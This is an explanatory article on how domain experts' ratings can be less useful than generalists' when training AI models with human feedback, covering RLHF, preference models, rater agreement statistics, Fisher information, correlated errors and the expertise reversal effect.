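# When Domain Expertise Makes Human Feedback for AI Worse

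## Human feedback and what it means for a rating to be worse

Human feedback means people's judgments of an AI model's outputs, which developers use to train or test the model. Most of it today concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which generate text by predicting what is likely to follow a prompt. A rater may pick the better of two answers, score one answer against a list of criteria, or write the answer the model should have given. Early projects relied largely on crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. Developers now also pay doctors, lawyers and scientists, expecting people trained in a field to judge work in it better than outsiders do.

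That expectation is usually right, but under some conditions a specialist's ratings are worse than a careful outsider's. Whether a rating counts as worse depends a good deal on what the developer wanted it for.

### How a judgment becomes a training signal

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

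1. People rank several outputs of the model by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. Where several people have ranked the same outputs, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority.
3. The developers fit a reward model to the result. This is a second model that gives a score to any output, including outputs that no person has seen.
4. They adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

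Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the last two steps and train the language model on the comparisons themselves.

Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the main reason for relying on comparisons is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong.

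Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol a healthy adult may take in a day. Answer A gives the usual ceiling of four grams and answer B gives six. A rater picks A. The reward model, at this point in its training, scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

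With these scores the formula gives a probability of about 0.43 that a rater prefers A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.85. Training reduces the loss by changing the reward model's parameters to raise A's score and lower B's. If the scores move to 0.9 and 0.1, the probability rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.37. The language model then earns more reward for answers that resemble A. If the rater had picked B, the same procedure would have pushed the language model towards six grams. The loss does not depend on who the rater was or why they made their choice, although some formal models multiply the score gap by a "rationality parameter" (β), which represents how reliably the rater picks the better answer.

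Developers often also ask raters how strong their preference is. Some early work on language models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters could not declare a tie. Lambert notes that the developers still reduced the answers to a binary signal before training the reward model.

Human feedback can also take forms other than comparisons. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes reward models that score an output against a rubric, a list of fine-grained criteria, instead of a general preference. For mathematics problems, a program can match the model's final answer to a verified one, so the human contribution is the answer key. People also write whole model answers, which the language model learns to imitate before any preference training starts. Gehrmann's larger point is that reward models and evaluation metrics both estimate how good an output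 is, the first to train a model and the second to monitor it. If the same kind of rater supplies the judgments for both, a mistake those raters share will pass from the training into the test that should have exposed it.

### Why developers pay specialists

Software engineers can check a model's work automatically because code either runs or fails, but there is no comparable test for a financial analysis or advertising copy. The Verge's feature *You Could Be Next*, which appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes how AI companies set out to create such tests by paying professionals to write down what good work in their fields consists of, at a total cost of billions of dollars. One professional, identified by the pseudonym Katya, took a job with Mercor, which sells training data, after losing her content-marketing career to automation. Several hundred people on her project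 spent hours on each task, writing a question that a user might ask, then an ideal answer, then a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal.

The trade has grown fast. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Handshake, which started as a job site for graduates, went from $5–10 million to nearly $1 billion in annualized AI-training revenue within about a year, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Business Recorder (2025) reported that in September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI laid off at least 500 people while shrinking its team of generalist "AI tutors", and announced plans to expand its specialist tutors tenfold.

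There is also a technical argument for this. Gehrmann writes that in many cases existing metrics and reward models already outperform non-expert raters, so only the highest-quality judgments can improve them further. Reinforcement learning may also produce errors that people find increasingly hard to detect.

Researchers often build the same expectation into their studies. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) excludes crowdworkers because they might not label specialist data satisfactorily, and it uses the experts' labels as ground truth. This is a reasonable way to measure how closely a model matches experts, but it cannot reveal that the experts were wrong, because any departure from their labels counts as someone else's error. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) is more cautious. Three communication scholars each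 made 1,050 judgments and mostly agreed, but the study treats their reasonable disagreements as evidence that expert labels are not ground truth. It therefore uses the experts' agreement with one another as the benchmark for how closely models and crowds agree with the median expert.

### Who counts as a specialist

A specialist, or expert, is a rater with training or professional experience in the field of the item under review. A generalist is a careful rater without that background, who may have had thorough training in the rating task. The definition includes "careful" because a study that compares well-briefed physicians with hurried crowdworkers cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of care.

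The word "expert" covers credentials, years of experience and demonstrated skill, and recruiters mix these freely. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published research on language models, chose 30 specialists by their credentials. Each met at least two of three conditions: a doctorate or several publications, at least two recent first-author papers at leading venues, and a record as a reviewer or similar standing. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking models, asked for relevant education, practical experience (working screenwriters, lawyers with a substantial practice) and familiarity with language models, then trained the raters on worked examples. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of machine translation, required its 35 professional translators to pass an editing test and an interview, while its 82 crowd-level "assessors" needed only a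 certified level of English.

The editing test shows that a person can repair a translation, but someone who does that well may still score other people's translations erratically. The only direct evidence that someone rates well is a record of their ratings on items whose correct rating is known.

Papers seldom let a reader check whether expert raters were consistent. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 language technology papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers frequently reported the raters' level of expertise but often left out how the raters had trained, how the researchers settled disagreements, and how much the raters agreed. These omissions were especially common in studies that evaluated models.

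### Four senses of "worse"

In the plainest sense, a worse rating is a less accurate one. A rating is inaccurate if it conflicts with a truth that someone establishes later or by other means, such as when a rater approves code that then crashes, or endorses a cancer diagnosis and the biopsy comes back negative. This sense applies only when there is a truth that does not come from the raters, and for much of what chatbots write there is none.

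Consistency is a weaker requirement, which ratings fail when two raters disagree about the same item or one rater gives it a different score a week later. Raw percentages of agreement are misleading because raters who accept nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement the raters reached beyond chance by the most they could have reached beyond chance. Suppose two physicians each accept 90 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 85. If they had accepted answers at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 82 on average, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. If each had accepted half the answers, chance agreement would have been 50, and the same 85 matching verdicts would have given a kappa of 0.70. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that can also handle more than two raters, missing ratings and graded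 scales.

For numerical scores researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Roughly, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items, as opposed to differences between raters and noise. It has versions, and the version matters. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists rated two answers on three questions each and reached an ICC of 0.826. That is an average-measures ICC, which describes the reliability of the three raters' mean. The standard conversion puts a single physiotherapist at about 0.61, and a developer who buys one rating per item is buying the lower figure. (Two answers are also very little to estimate it from.)

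The level of agreement among raters does not show how good they are, since even raters who agree may share a mistake. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* had a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator judge 70 pairs of answers to questions about medicines, with one answer in each pair by a physician and the other by a chatbot. They agreed closely on which answer was better, choosing the physician's in 69, 68 and 70 cases (alpha = 0.943). Agreement was much lower on which answers contained false information (alpha = 0.486). The expert reported errors in 56 percent of the chatbot's answers, the beginner in 46 percent and the advanced evaluator in 33 percent. The expert may have caught errors that the others missed or may have been too strict, and the low alpha does not show which.

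A rating can also be accurate and consistent but nearly useless because it adds little information. Informativeness is how much one judgment reduces the learner's uncertainty about what it is trying to learn. If the learner can already predict a verdict with 99 percent confidence, hearing it removes at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty, compared with up to one bit for a verdict that could go either way. The rating format also limits informativeness. A specialist may carefully separate "slightly better" from "much better", but that distinction is lost when the developer reduces the scale to a binary choice.

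In the remaining sense, a rating is worse when it poorly reflects the preferences of the people who will use the system. Gehrmann argues that the data for a reward model should reflect the preferences of the model's intended audience, which can be very broad. Specialists are a small and unusual part of most audiences.

### A physician and a patient rate the same answer

A patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether she can use ibuprofen for a sore knee, and she and a physician compare two answers. One is warm and easy to read, and tells her that a few tablets will do no harm. The other warns of an "elevated risk of gastrointestinal haemorrhage" and recommends "an alternative analgesic". The patient prefers the first answer and the physician prefers the second. The physician's rating is the better judgment of medical content, and a reward model trained to match the patient's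 would be dangerous. But if the physician also gives the second answer full marks for clarity, the patient is the better judge of that, because a warning she cannot understand does not protect her.

A similar split appears in studies of real answers. Patients in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* rated ChatGPT's answers well above an expert panel's answers for both empathy and usefulness. The mean usefulness scores were 4.04 and 2.98, according to the review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. But another review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, reports that answers rated higher for empathy have sometimes agreed less with the scientific consensus and had more potential for harm. Laypeople and physicians may also mean different things by empathy. According to *What is Artificial Intelligence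 (AI) “Empathy”?*, laypeople tend to define it by the quality of the whole relationship, while physicians put relatively more weight on their own emotional experience.

Patients do not always rate chatbot replies highly. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel judged replies from physicians and a chatbot to messages from people with cancer. The panel trusted both about equally for general education. When the message concerned a medical decision, 49 percent of the panel's ratings of the chatbot's replies were in the two lowest categories of trustworthiness, compared with 7 percent for the physicians' replies.

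### The purpose of a rating decides which sense matters

Coyne gives three models of what raters are for. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Under *evidence*, they supply information the designers lack, either about facts or about what a community believes and prefers. Under *authority*, they settle a question because they represent the public, as a "mini-legislature" would, and their verdict gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree with it. The four senses above correspond fairly closely to these models, though Coyne does not use them.

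| Purpose | Coyne's example | Whom to choose | What makes a rating worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | People who judge as the designers would | Departure from the designers' judgment |
| Evidence about facts | Is the stated medication dosage correct? | People with expertise in the field | Inaccuracy |
| Evidence about preferences | Is it offensive to repeat offensive song lyrics? | A representative pool, or people who know the community's views well | Poor fit with the community |
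| Authority | Should the model take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | A random or representative sample | An unrepresentative pool |

A specialist has a clear advantage only in the second row, and expertise can be a handicap in the first. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. They could therefore have rejected a specialist for correctly disagreeing with them. As an exception, Coyne allows that designers who want the model to track the facts should pick raters who can do so.

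Whether agreement statistics are informative also depends on the purpose of the feedback. If raters are judging a fact, agreement suggests that they are converging on something real. But disagreement is part of the finding when the aim is to learn what a population thinks, and a developer who drops raters with low agreement loses that part. A panel of specialists with a high kappa may then be the worst choice, since their shared training could be why they agree.

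Coyne recommends that developers split ratings into separate dimensions and use a different process for each. For the warfarin question, a pharmacist could assess the drug interaction, patients could rate clarity, and the company's own staff could rate tone. Much of current practice is less specific. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT told raters to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that raters could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, personal judgment or community standards. Specialists can fill this gap with their own professional standards. If asked only to pick the better answer, one physician may choose based on safety and another based on completeness, and the reward model receives each choice without the criterion behind it.

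## Formal models: when a more accurate rater teaches the learner less

The reward model learns from a comparison only which answer the rater chose. If a specialist always picks the better answer, her choices rank the answers correctly but don't show how much better one is than another. Occasional mistakes do show this, because people mix up answers of similar quality more often than answers that differ widely. Under some conditions, then, a less accurate rater gives the model more information. This argument is mathematical, and the studies that tested it on the choice of raters used simulated ones, so it depends heavily on its assumptions.

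### The choice model

With the rationality parameter β included, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−βΔ)

Here Δ is the quality of A minus the quality of B. A rater with β = 0 picks at random, and as β rises, the chance of picking the better answer rises toward 100 percent. Researchers call a rater who follows this formula "Boltzmann-rational". The error rate depends only on the product βΔ, so a poor rater on an easy pair can be right as often as an expert on a hard one. The rater picks the better answer 73 percent of the time when βΔ is 1 and 99.9 percent of the time when it is 6.9.

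In the earlier paracetamol question, suppose the correct answer, A, has two rivals. One gives the same maximum dose in a clumsy sentence, and the other gives six grams as the maximum. A pharmacist who never errs prefers A to both rivals every time, so the reward model receives the same label for both comparisons. A generalist might prefer A to the clumsy answer 60 percent of the time and to the six-gram answer 95 percent of the time. Solving the formula for βΔ gives 0.41 and 2.94, so the learner can infer that the second gap is about seven times the first. Given the generalist's β, the learner can also calculate the size of each gap.

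Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) base their argument in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* on this observation. They call raters "teachers."

### How much one comparison reveals

Fisher information measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity. With n independent comparisons, the standard error of a good estimate is roughly 1/√(n × information). If the learner knows β, one comparison carries this much information about the gap Δ:

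β² p(1 − p)

where p is the chance that the rater picks the better answer. The formula comes from asking how much the log-probability of the rater's choice changes when Δ changes slightly. The rate of change is β(1 − p) if the rater picks A and −βp if the rater picks B. Squaring each value and weighting it by its probability gives β²p(1 − p).

As β rises, the first factor, β², grows because a sharper rater's choices respond more strongly to a difference in quality. The second factor shrinks because the rater makes fewer mistakes, and eventually shrinks much faster than β² grows. For a fixed gap, the product peaks near βΔ = 2.4.

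| Chance of picking the better answer | βΔ | Information about the gap, as a share of the peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.41 | 9% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 52% |
| 92% | 2.40 | 100% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 48% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 11% |

A rater who almost always judges a pair correctly reveals roughly as much about the size of the gap between the two options as a rater who is right only 60 percent of the time.

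The number of mistakes each rater makes helps explain this. Over 1,000 comparisons with the same gap, the 92 percent rater makes about 83 mistakes, give or take nine, so the estimate of βΔ falls between about 2.3 and 2.5. The 99.9 percent rater makes one mistake on average. If she makes two, the estimate is 6.2, and if she makes none, it is infinite.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that an answer usually appears in only one comparison. Developers do not collect 1,000 comparisons of the same pair. The reward model combines evidence from answers with similar features, so a rater's mistakes matter only if they recur across many similar pairs.

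This result is easy to confuse with the familiar advice to choose questions whose verdict is a toss-up. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) derives a similar term, q(1 − q), for the training signal in one yes-or-no label, and that term is largest when the verdict is a toss-up. The advice is right for choosing among questions, but it does not imply that a coin-flipping rater is the best one to ask. When the pair stays the same and the rater changes, β² changes too, and the peak moves from 50 percent to 92 percent.

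Real raters may fall below that peak. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) reports that annotators and researchers disagreed 23 to 37 percent of the time in three well-known RLHF projects. If all the disagreement came from independent random mistakes by equally good raters, those raters would be right roughly 75 to 87 percent of the time. In that range, a more accurate rater teaches more about the gap as well as the order. A simulation in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) is consistent with this, because the trained system performed worse when the labels had twice as much noise. Doubling the noise turns a rater who is right 90 percent of the time about a given pair into one who is right 75 percent of the time, which loses nearly half of the information about the gap, according to the table above.

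But an average doesn't show how much the pairs differ. A batch of medical comparisons may contain hard pairs, on which physicians disagree, and easy pairs, in which one answer has a mistake that every physician spots. The loss of information affects the easy pairs.

### Learners that choose whom to ask

Barnett and colleagues let the learner choose which rater to query. The learner keeps a probability for every candidate reward function and updates these probabilities after each answer. Before each comparison, it calculates how much an answer from each available rater should reduce its expected error, then queries the rater with the largest expected reduction. It has every rater's β in advance.

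Barnett and colleagues prove that the learner's belief converges on the true reward function as random comparisons accumulate, provided the raters' β is positive and finite. Each new choice shifts the odds between the true function and any false one. On average, the shift favours the true function by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is positive whenever the two functions predict different choice probabilities. The shifts add up without limit, so the probability of the false function falls to zero. At β = 0, every reward function predicts that both options are equally likely to be chosen. At infinite β, two functions that rank a pair the same way predict the same choice, even if they disagree about how much better one option is, so the choice doesn't change the odds between them.

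In the simulation, the learner had to learn how much a user cares about a restaurant's cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. It could ask 21 teachers, with β spaced evenly from 0 to 4, and it saw 100 random pairs of restaurants. Barnett and colleagues repeated this 100 times with new preferences. Choosing the teacher by expected usefulness beat always asking the most rational teacher, choosing at random, and always asking the teacher with β = 1. The most useful β also fell as the learner gathered data. Early on, highly accurate teachers were the fastest way to learn whether the user liked or disliked each feature. Once the learner knew this, it chose noisier teachers to find out how much each feature mattered.

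These "less rational" teachers were still very good by ordinary standards. The weights in the simulation ran from −10 to 10, and two of the features ran from 1 to 10. If two restaurants differ by two points on a feature with a weight of 5, they are ten units apart, and a teacher with β = 1 would pick the wrong one about once in 22,000 comparisons. The simulation is a reason to use raters who make mistakes on close calls, but not a reason to hire careless ones.

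Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, reach a similar conclusion from information theory, for learners that watch people act instead of asking them to compare options. They measure mutual information, which is how much a person's behavior reveals, on average, about their goals. Suppose one action is always better than another, but the learner does not know by how much. A perfectly rational person always takes the better action, so the mutual information is zero, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person takes it with a probability that differs for each possible gap, so the mutual information reaches its maximum. However, "behavior" in this proof means the person's exact choice probabilities, which a learner has to estimate from many choices.

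Their simulations also covered kinds of irrationality other than random noise. In small artificial decision problems, seven of eight kinds of irrationality had at least one setting that taught the learner more than perfect rationality did. In a driving task with four possible sets of preferences, simulated drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their preferences. Out of a possible 1.39 units of information, the learner gained 0.696 from the short-sighted drivers and 0.004 from the far-sighted ones. In all of these comparisons, the learner knew exactly which bias the person had.

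### Uneven expertise

A single β per rater describes a specialist poorly, because a specialist is reliable in one field and may be no better than anyone else outside it. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) makes β depend on the pair being compared. The learner then has to infer which raters are reliable on which questions without observing anyone's β.

They trained simulated robots on comparisons from four artificial teachers, each with its own area of competence. In one version the system drew a teacher at random for each comparison, and in another it used the teacher with the highest β for that comparison. Using the most expert teacher raised the average final score from 396 to 756 on a pole-balancing task and from 259 to 890 on a walking task. (The averages come from five runs, and on the balancing task the scores varied widely.)

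This result need not contradict that of Barnett and colleagues, because the two studies compared different things. Drawing one of four specialists at random often sends a question to someone who can barely answer it, which corresponds to the top rows of the table above. Daniels-Koch and Freedman did not test a rater who was slightly less accurate than the best. They also scored the trained robot's performance, whereas Barnett and colleagues scored the learner's estimate of the reward. For a developer, getting the question to someone in the right field probably matters more than small changes in that person's error rate.

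Some comparisons lie outside every teacher's field. If one answer is about a drug's side effects and the other about its tax treatment, neither a physician nor a tax lawyer is well placed to choose between them. In the simulation, these comparisons had a low β for all four teachers.

Freedman and colleagues add costs, and a learner that must decide when to ask as well as whom. In their example, a system recommends conferences to a doctoral student. Papers on applications have a relevance of 8, papers on benchmarks 5 and papers on theory 1, but the system does not know these numbers and can only ask professors which kind of paper is better. One conference publishes 80 percent applications and 20 percent theory, so its average relevance is 6.6. A second publishes 20 percent applications and 80 percent benchmarks, and averages 5.6. If applications were worth 6 instead of 8, the second conference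 would be the better choice, although the order of the three kinds of paper would be the same. A professor who never errs reveals only that order, so the system cannot learn from their answers which conference is better. Freedman and colleagues conclude that it will sometimes be better to ask the noisy Professor 2 (β = 0.01) than the accurate Professor 3 (β = 50).

The principle is sound, but Professor 2 is an odd choice. On a gap of 3 she is right only 50.7 percent of the time, and an estimate of that gap from 1,000 of her answers about the one pair would have a standard error of about 6. The experiment also does not show that noise like hers was useful. The system that chose its own professor learned more accurate relevance scores than a version that received one at random and systems that relied on Professor 2, but the test did not include a system that always asked Professor 3.

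### When the order is enough

For some purposes the size of the gap doesn't matter. Sun and colleagues note that if a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of several outputs, any model that orders the outputs correctly makes the same pick. A specialist who never errs is then the ideal rater. Noise brings no benefit in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) either. In one of its experiments, a third of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions, and performance followed the same trend as with clean labels, with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theorem guarantees that trend for noisy labels only with more comparisons than clean labels need.

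How much better one answer is than another matters when a system has to make trade-offs. If a change to a medical chatbot makes 95 percent of its answers slightly clearer and 5 percent dangerous, knowing only which answer in each pair is better isn't enough to decide whether to make the change. Reinforcement learning involves a similar trade-off in most RLHF systems, because developers penalize the language model for moving away from its starting point, and the size of the reward gap determines how far it is worth moving.

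The most direct support from later theory concerns people who want different things. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study a population in which each user follows the choice model with their own preferences. They ask how far the average satisfaction of users can fall below the best achievable level when a developer sees only comparisons. If every user supplies one comparison, then for any training method there are populations in which the best achievable average is larger than the actual one by a factor of at least

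(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

even with unlimited data. With satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1, the factor is 1.08 at β = 1 and about 5 at β = 10. More consistent users thus make the worst case worse.

In a small example, 60 of 100 users prefer A by 0.1 and 40 prefer B by 0.9, so B gives far more satisfaction on average. At β = 20, nearly everyone votes for their own favorite, and A wins 53 percent of comparisons. At β = 2, choices are noisier, so the 60 users with a weak preference for A often pick B, and A wins only 39 percent. A developer who picks the option with the higher win rate would therefore correctly choose B only in the noisier case.

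The factor that Gölz and colleagues derive is a worst case, and the difficulty comes from conflicting preferences, not expertise. Still, their result shows that when a learner can't observe how strong preferences are, this can cause a loss that more data of the same kind will not repair.

### Getting the size of the gap from accurate raters

A developer who needs the size of the gap can change the pairs instead of hiring a less accurate rater. For a toss-up pair, the information about the gap is β²/4, which keeps rising with β, so the specialist is then the better teacher in every respect.

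Suppose a specialist is right 99.9 percent of the time when she compares answers A and B. If the quality of a third answer, C, is halfway between theirs, she is right about 97 percent of the time when she compares C with either one. The developer can split the same number of comparisons evenly between A against C and C against B, then add the two estimated gaps. This gives about seven times as much information about the gap between A and B as comparing them directly, and about four-fifths as much as the 92 percent rater would provide on the original pair.

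In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in systems that collect comparisons while they train. Such systems often compare the current model's answer with one from an older, weaker model. The new answer wins nearly every time, even if it is far from the best possible, so the comparison provides little information about how to improve it. In the guarantees for earlier algorithms, the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Chen and colleagues periodically replace the weaker model with an updated one and prove that the number then grows only polynomially.

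The most useful pairs for an accurate rater are answers that differ in content but are nearly equal in quality. Comparing two nearly identical answers reveals little about which features make an answer good. When Daniels-Koch and Freedman chose pairs purely for their similarity, the score on the balancing task fell from 756 to 580.

A rater's response time also carries information, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) prove that, for a simple linear reward, the estimation error of a learner trained only on choices grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while adding response times reduces the growth to polynomial. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise finds that response times add information on pairs with a strong preference,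 where choices alone are least informative. The experiments by Sawarni and colleagues used images, which people take in at a glance. A specialist who compares two long legal memos spends most of her time reading and checking, and that time depends on the text. Asking raters how strong their preferences are can also help. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) trains on judgments of which of two preferences is stronger.

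### When the learner does not know β

All the gains from noisy raters described so far depend on the learner knowing how noisy the raters are. Otherwise it can estimate only the product βΔ, so it can't tell whether a rater who is right 75 percent of the time is a good judge of a close pair or a poor judge of an easy one.

Freedman and colleagues show that if several raters judge the same pair, the learner can infer their β values relative to one another from their error rates. To get absolute values, the learner must know the true gap for at least one pair. Other methods estimate reliability and reward together, including those in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues, 2026) and *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025). The second lets reliability depend on the rater's characteristics. *Trust,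 Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) analyzes a limitation of joint estimation. Its model allows a negative β for raters who systematically prefer the worse answer. Reversing the whole reward function and the sign of every rater's β then predicts the same choices, so the learner cannot tell from comparisons alone which version is true.

Freedman and colleagues point out that most deployed systems do not estimate β for each rater, but treat all feedback as if it came from one person. Suppose such a system assumes β = 1 and receives labels from a specialist whose β is 3. On pairs where she makes some mistakes, it will estimate the reward gaps at three times their true size. In a field where raters are less reliable than it assumes, the same system will underestimate the gaps. A mixed pool of raters can therefore distort the reward model even if each rater is usually right.

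Mistakes that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones. If a physician always marks down plain language, a learner that allows only for random noise will infer that plain language is bad. Chan and colleagues gave data from people with systematic biases to learners that assumed the errors were random. The results were sometimes worse than if the learner had ignored the data and kept its initial guess. Learners often did much better when given the right type of bias to assume, even without its exact strength. Chan and colleagues therefore see irrationality as an advantage only for a learner that models it well.

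### Errors that raters share

Developers often average several raters to remove individual mistakes. Averaging works well if the raters err independently, but specialists who learned from the same textbooks may make the same mistakes. If every pair of raters has an error correlation of ρ, a panel of m raters is worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Dividing the variance of one rater's error by this number gives the variance of the panel's average.

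In an invented example, experts' individual errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, while generalists' errors have a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.1.

| Panel size | Variance of the experts' average | Variance of the generalists' average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.20 |

One expert is twice as precise as one generalist, but once the panels reach four members, the generalists' average is more precise. The five experts together are about as precise as 1.5 independent experts, and the five generalists about as precise as 3.6 independent generalists. Even an unlimited number of experts would not match the five generalists, because the variance of the experts' average cannot fall below 0.60.

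The outcome is sensitive to the correlation between the experts' errors, and five experts would beat five generalists if it were below 0.45. The lower rows also don't apply to a developer who buys a single rating per item, for whom the expert is the better choice.

The calculation assumes that each group is right on average. If all the experts share a bias, averaging doesn't remove it. A shared bias of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the mean squared error however many experts there are, which brings the total for the panel of five to 0.93.

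How much a shared error matters also depends on the learner. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study a model (the "student") that learns from several imperfect supervisors, which may be other models, simple rules or human experts. Under their assumptions of squared error and a linear student, the student absorbs the errors that fit patterns it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two situations have supervisors with the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. By the same logic, a specialist's consistent dislike of short answers could do more harm than a generalist's larger but scattered mistakes, because a reward model can easily learn to penalize short answers.

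Measuring how much the supervisors disagree does not solve the problem, since they may share a mistake. Li and Cai construct two situations in which each of two supervisors answers every question the same way, but the truth differs between the situations. In one, the student should give the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 and the second 3/8, and in the other the weights should be reversed. No amount of unlabeled data can distinguish the two situations. Items with independently verified answers can, and few may be needed, because the number required to choose the weights depends on how many supervisors there are and how their answers differ, not on the complexity of the student.

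## Experiments on guidance: the expertise reversal effect

The formal models take each rater's accuracy as given. In practice, accuracy also depends on the instructions, which in a labeling project can run to many pages of definitions, worked examples and scoring criteria. Since the 1990s, educational psychologists have studied how such guidance affects people with different levels of knowledge. They found that techniques that work very well with beginners can stop working, and sometimes backfire, with people who know more. Sweller, Ayres and colleagues call this the expertise reversal effect in their 2003 review of the same name.

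The expertise reversal effect comes from experiments on learning, in which people typically study some material with more or less help and then take a test. Applying it to raters is therefore an inference. The nearest direct evidence comes from studies of medical assessors and exam markers.

### How help becomes a burden

The usual explanation rests on the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is consciously thinking about. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) describes it roughly as follows. Working memory can handle only a few new items at a time. Long-term memory has no practical limit and stores knowledge in organized structures called schemas, which let a person treat many details as one item. An electrician may see a familiar part of a wiring diagram as a single circuit where a beginner sees a dozen symbols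 and lines.

A beginner has no schema to suggest what to do next and falls back on trial and error, which fills working memory and leaves little room for learning. A written explanation substitutes for the missing schema. An experienced person already has the schema, so the explanation gives them a second version of something they know, and working out how the two versions correspond also takes up working memory. The problem is worse if they can't avoid reading the explanation, for example because it is printed inside the diagram.

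Guidance can also contradict what a person knows. Kalyuga cites the psychologist Richard Mayer's suggestion that learners' existing mental models may conflict with the model in the teaching material. Experts have well-refined models of their own, and reconciling them with the material's model takes effort.

Some of the evidence fits this account closely. In several studies, the more knowledgeable learners said the material was easier without the extra explanations. But the same results could have other causes. McNamara and colleagues found that knowledgeable readers drew better inferences from a science text with fewer explanations, and they thought the gaps had made those readers engage more actively with it.

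### What the experiments found

In a 1998 experiment, Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller followed trainees learning to read electrical wiring diagrams. Some studied diagrams with explanations embedded in them, and others studied the diagrams alone. At first the explanations raised scores by 1.67 standard deviations on a test of operation and troubleshooting and by 1.89 on a test of fault-finding. After intensive training, the trainees who studied with explanations scored 0.44 and 0.88 standard deviations below those who had only the diagrams.

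*Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill, 2024) describes another experiment, which Kalyuga and Sweller ran in 2004 with 42 Year 9 pupils at a Catholic girls' school in Sydney. They used a pretest on coordinate geometry to divide the pupils into a more knowledgeable and a less knowledgeable half. Within each half, they randomly assigned pupils either to solve eight problems unaided or to receive the same eight with full solutions to the four odd-numbered ones. The pupils given worked solutions finished 1.20 standard deviations ahead of the others in the less knowledgeable half, but 0.36 behind in the more knowledgeable half.

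That second figure is weak evidence of harm. Each group had about ten pupils, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −1.2 to +0.5, and He-Yueya and colleagues report no significant difference. The contrast between the two halves was significant, so the experiment shows that worked solutions lose their value as knowledge grows. Whether they become harmful is a separate question, and it matters more to anyone who writes instructions for specialists, because useless guidance only wastes some of their time.

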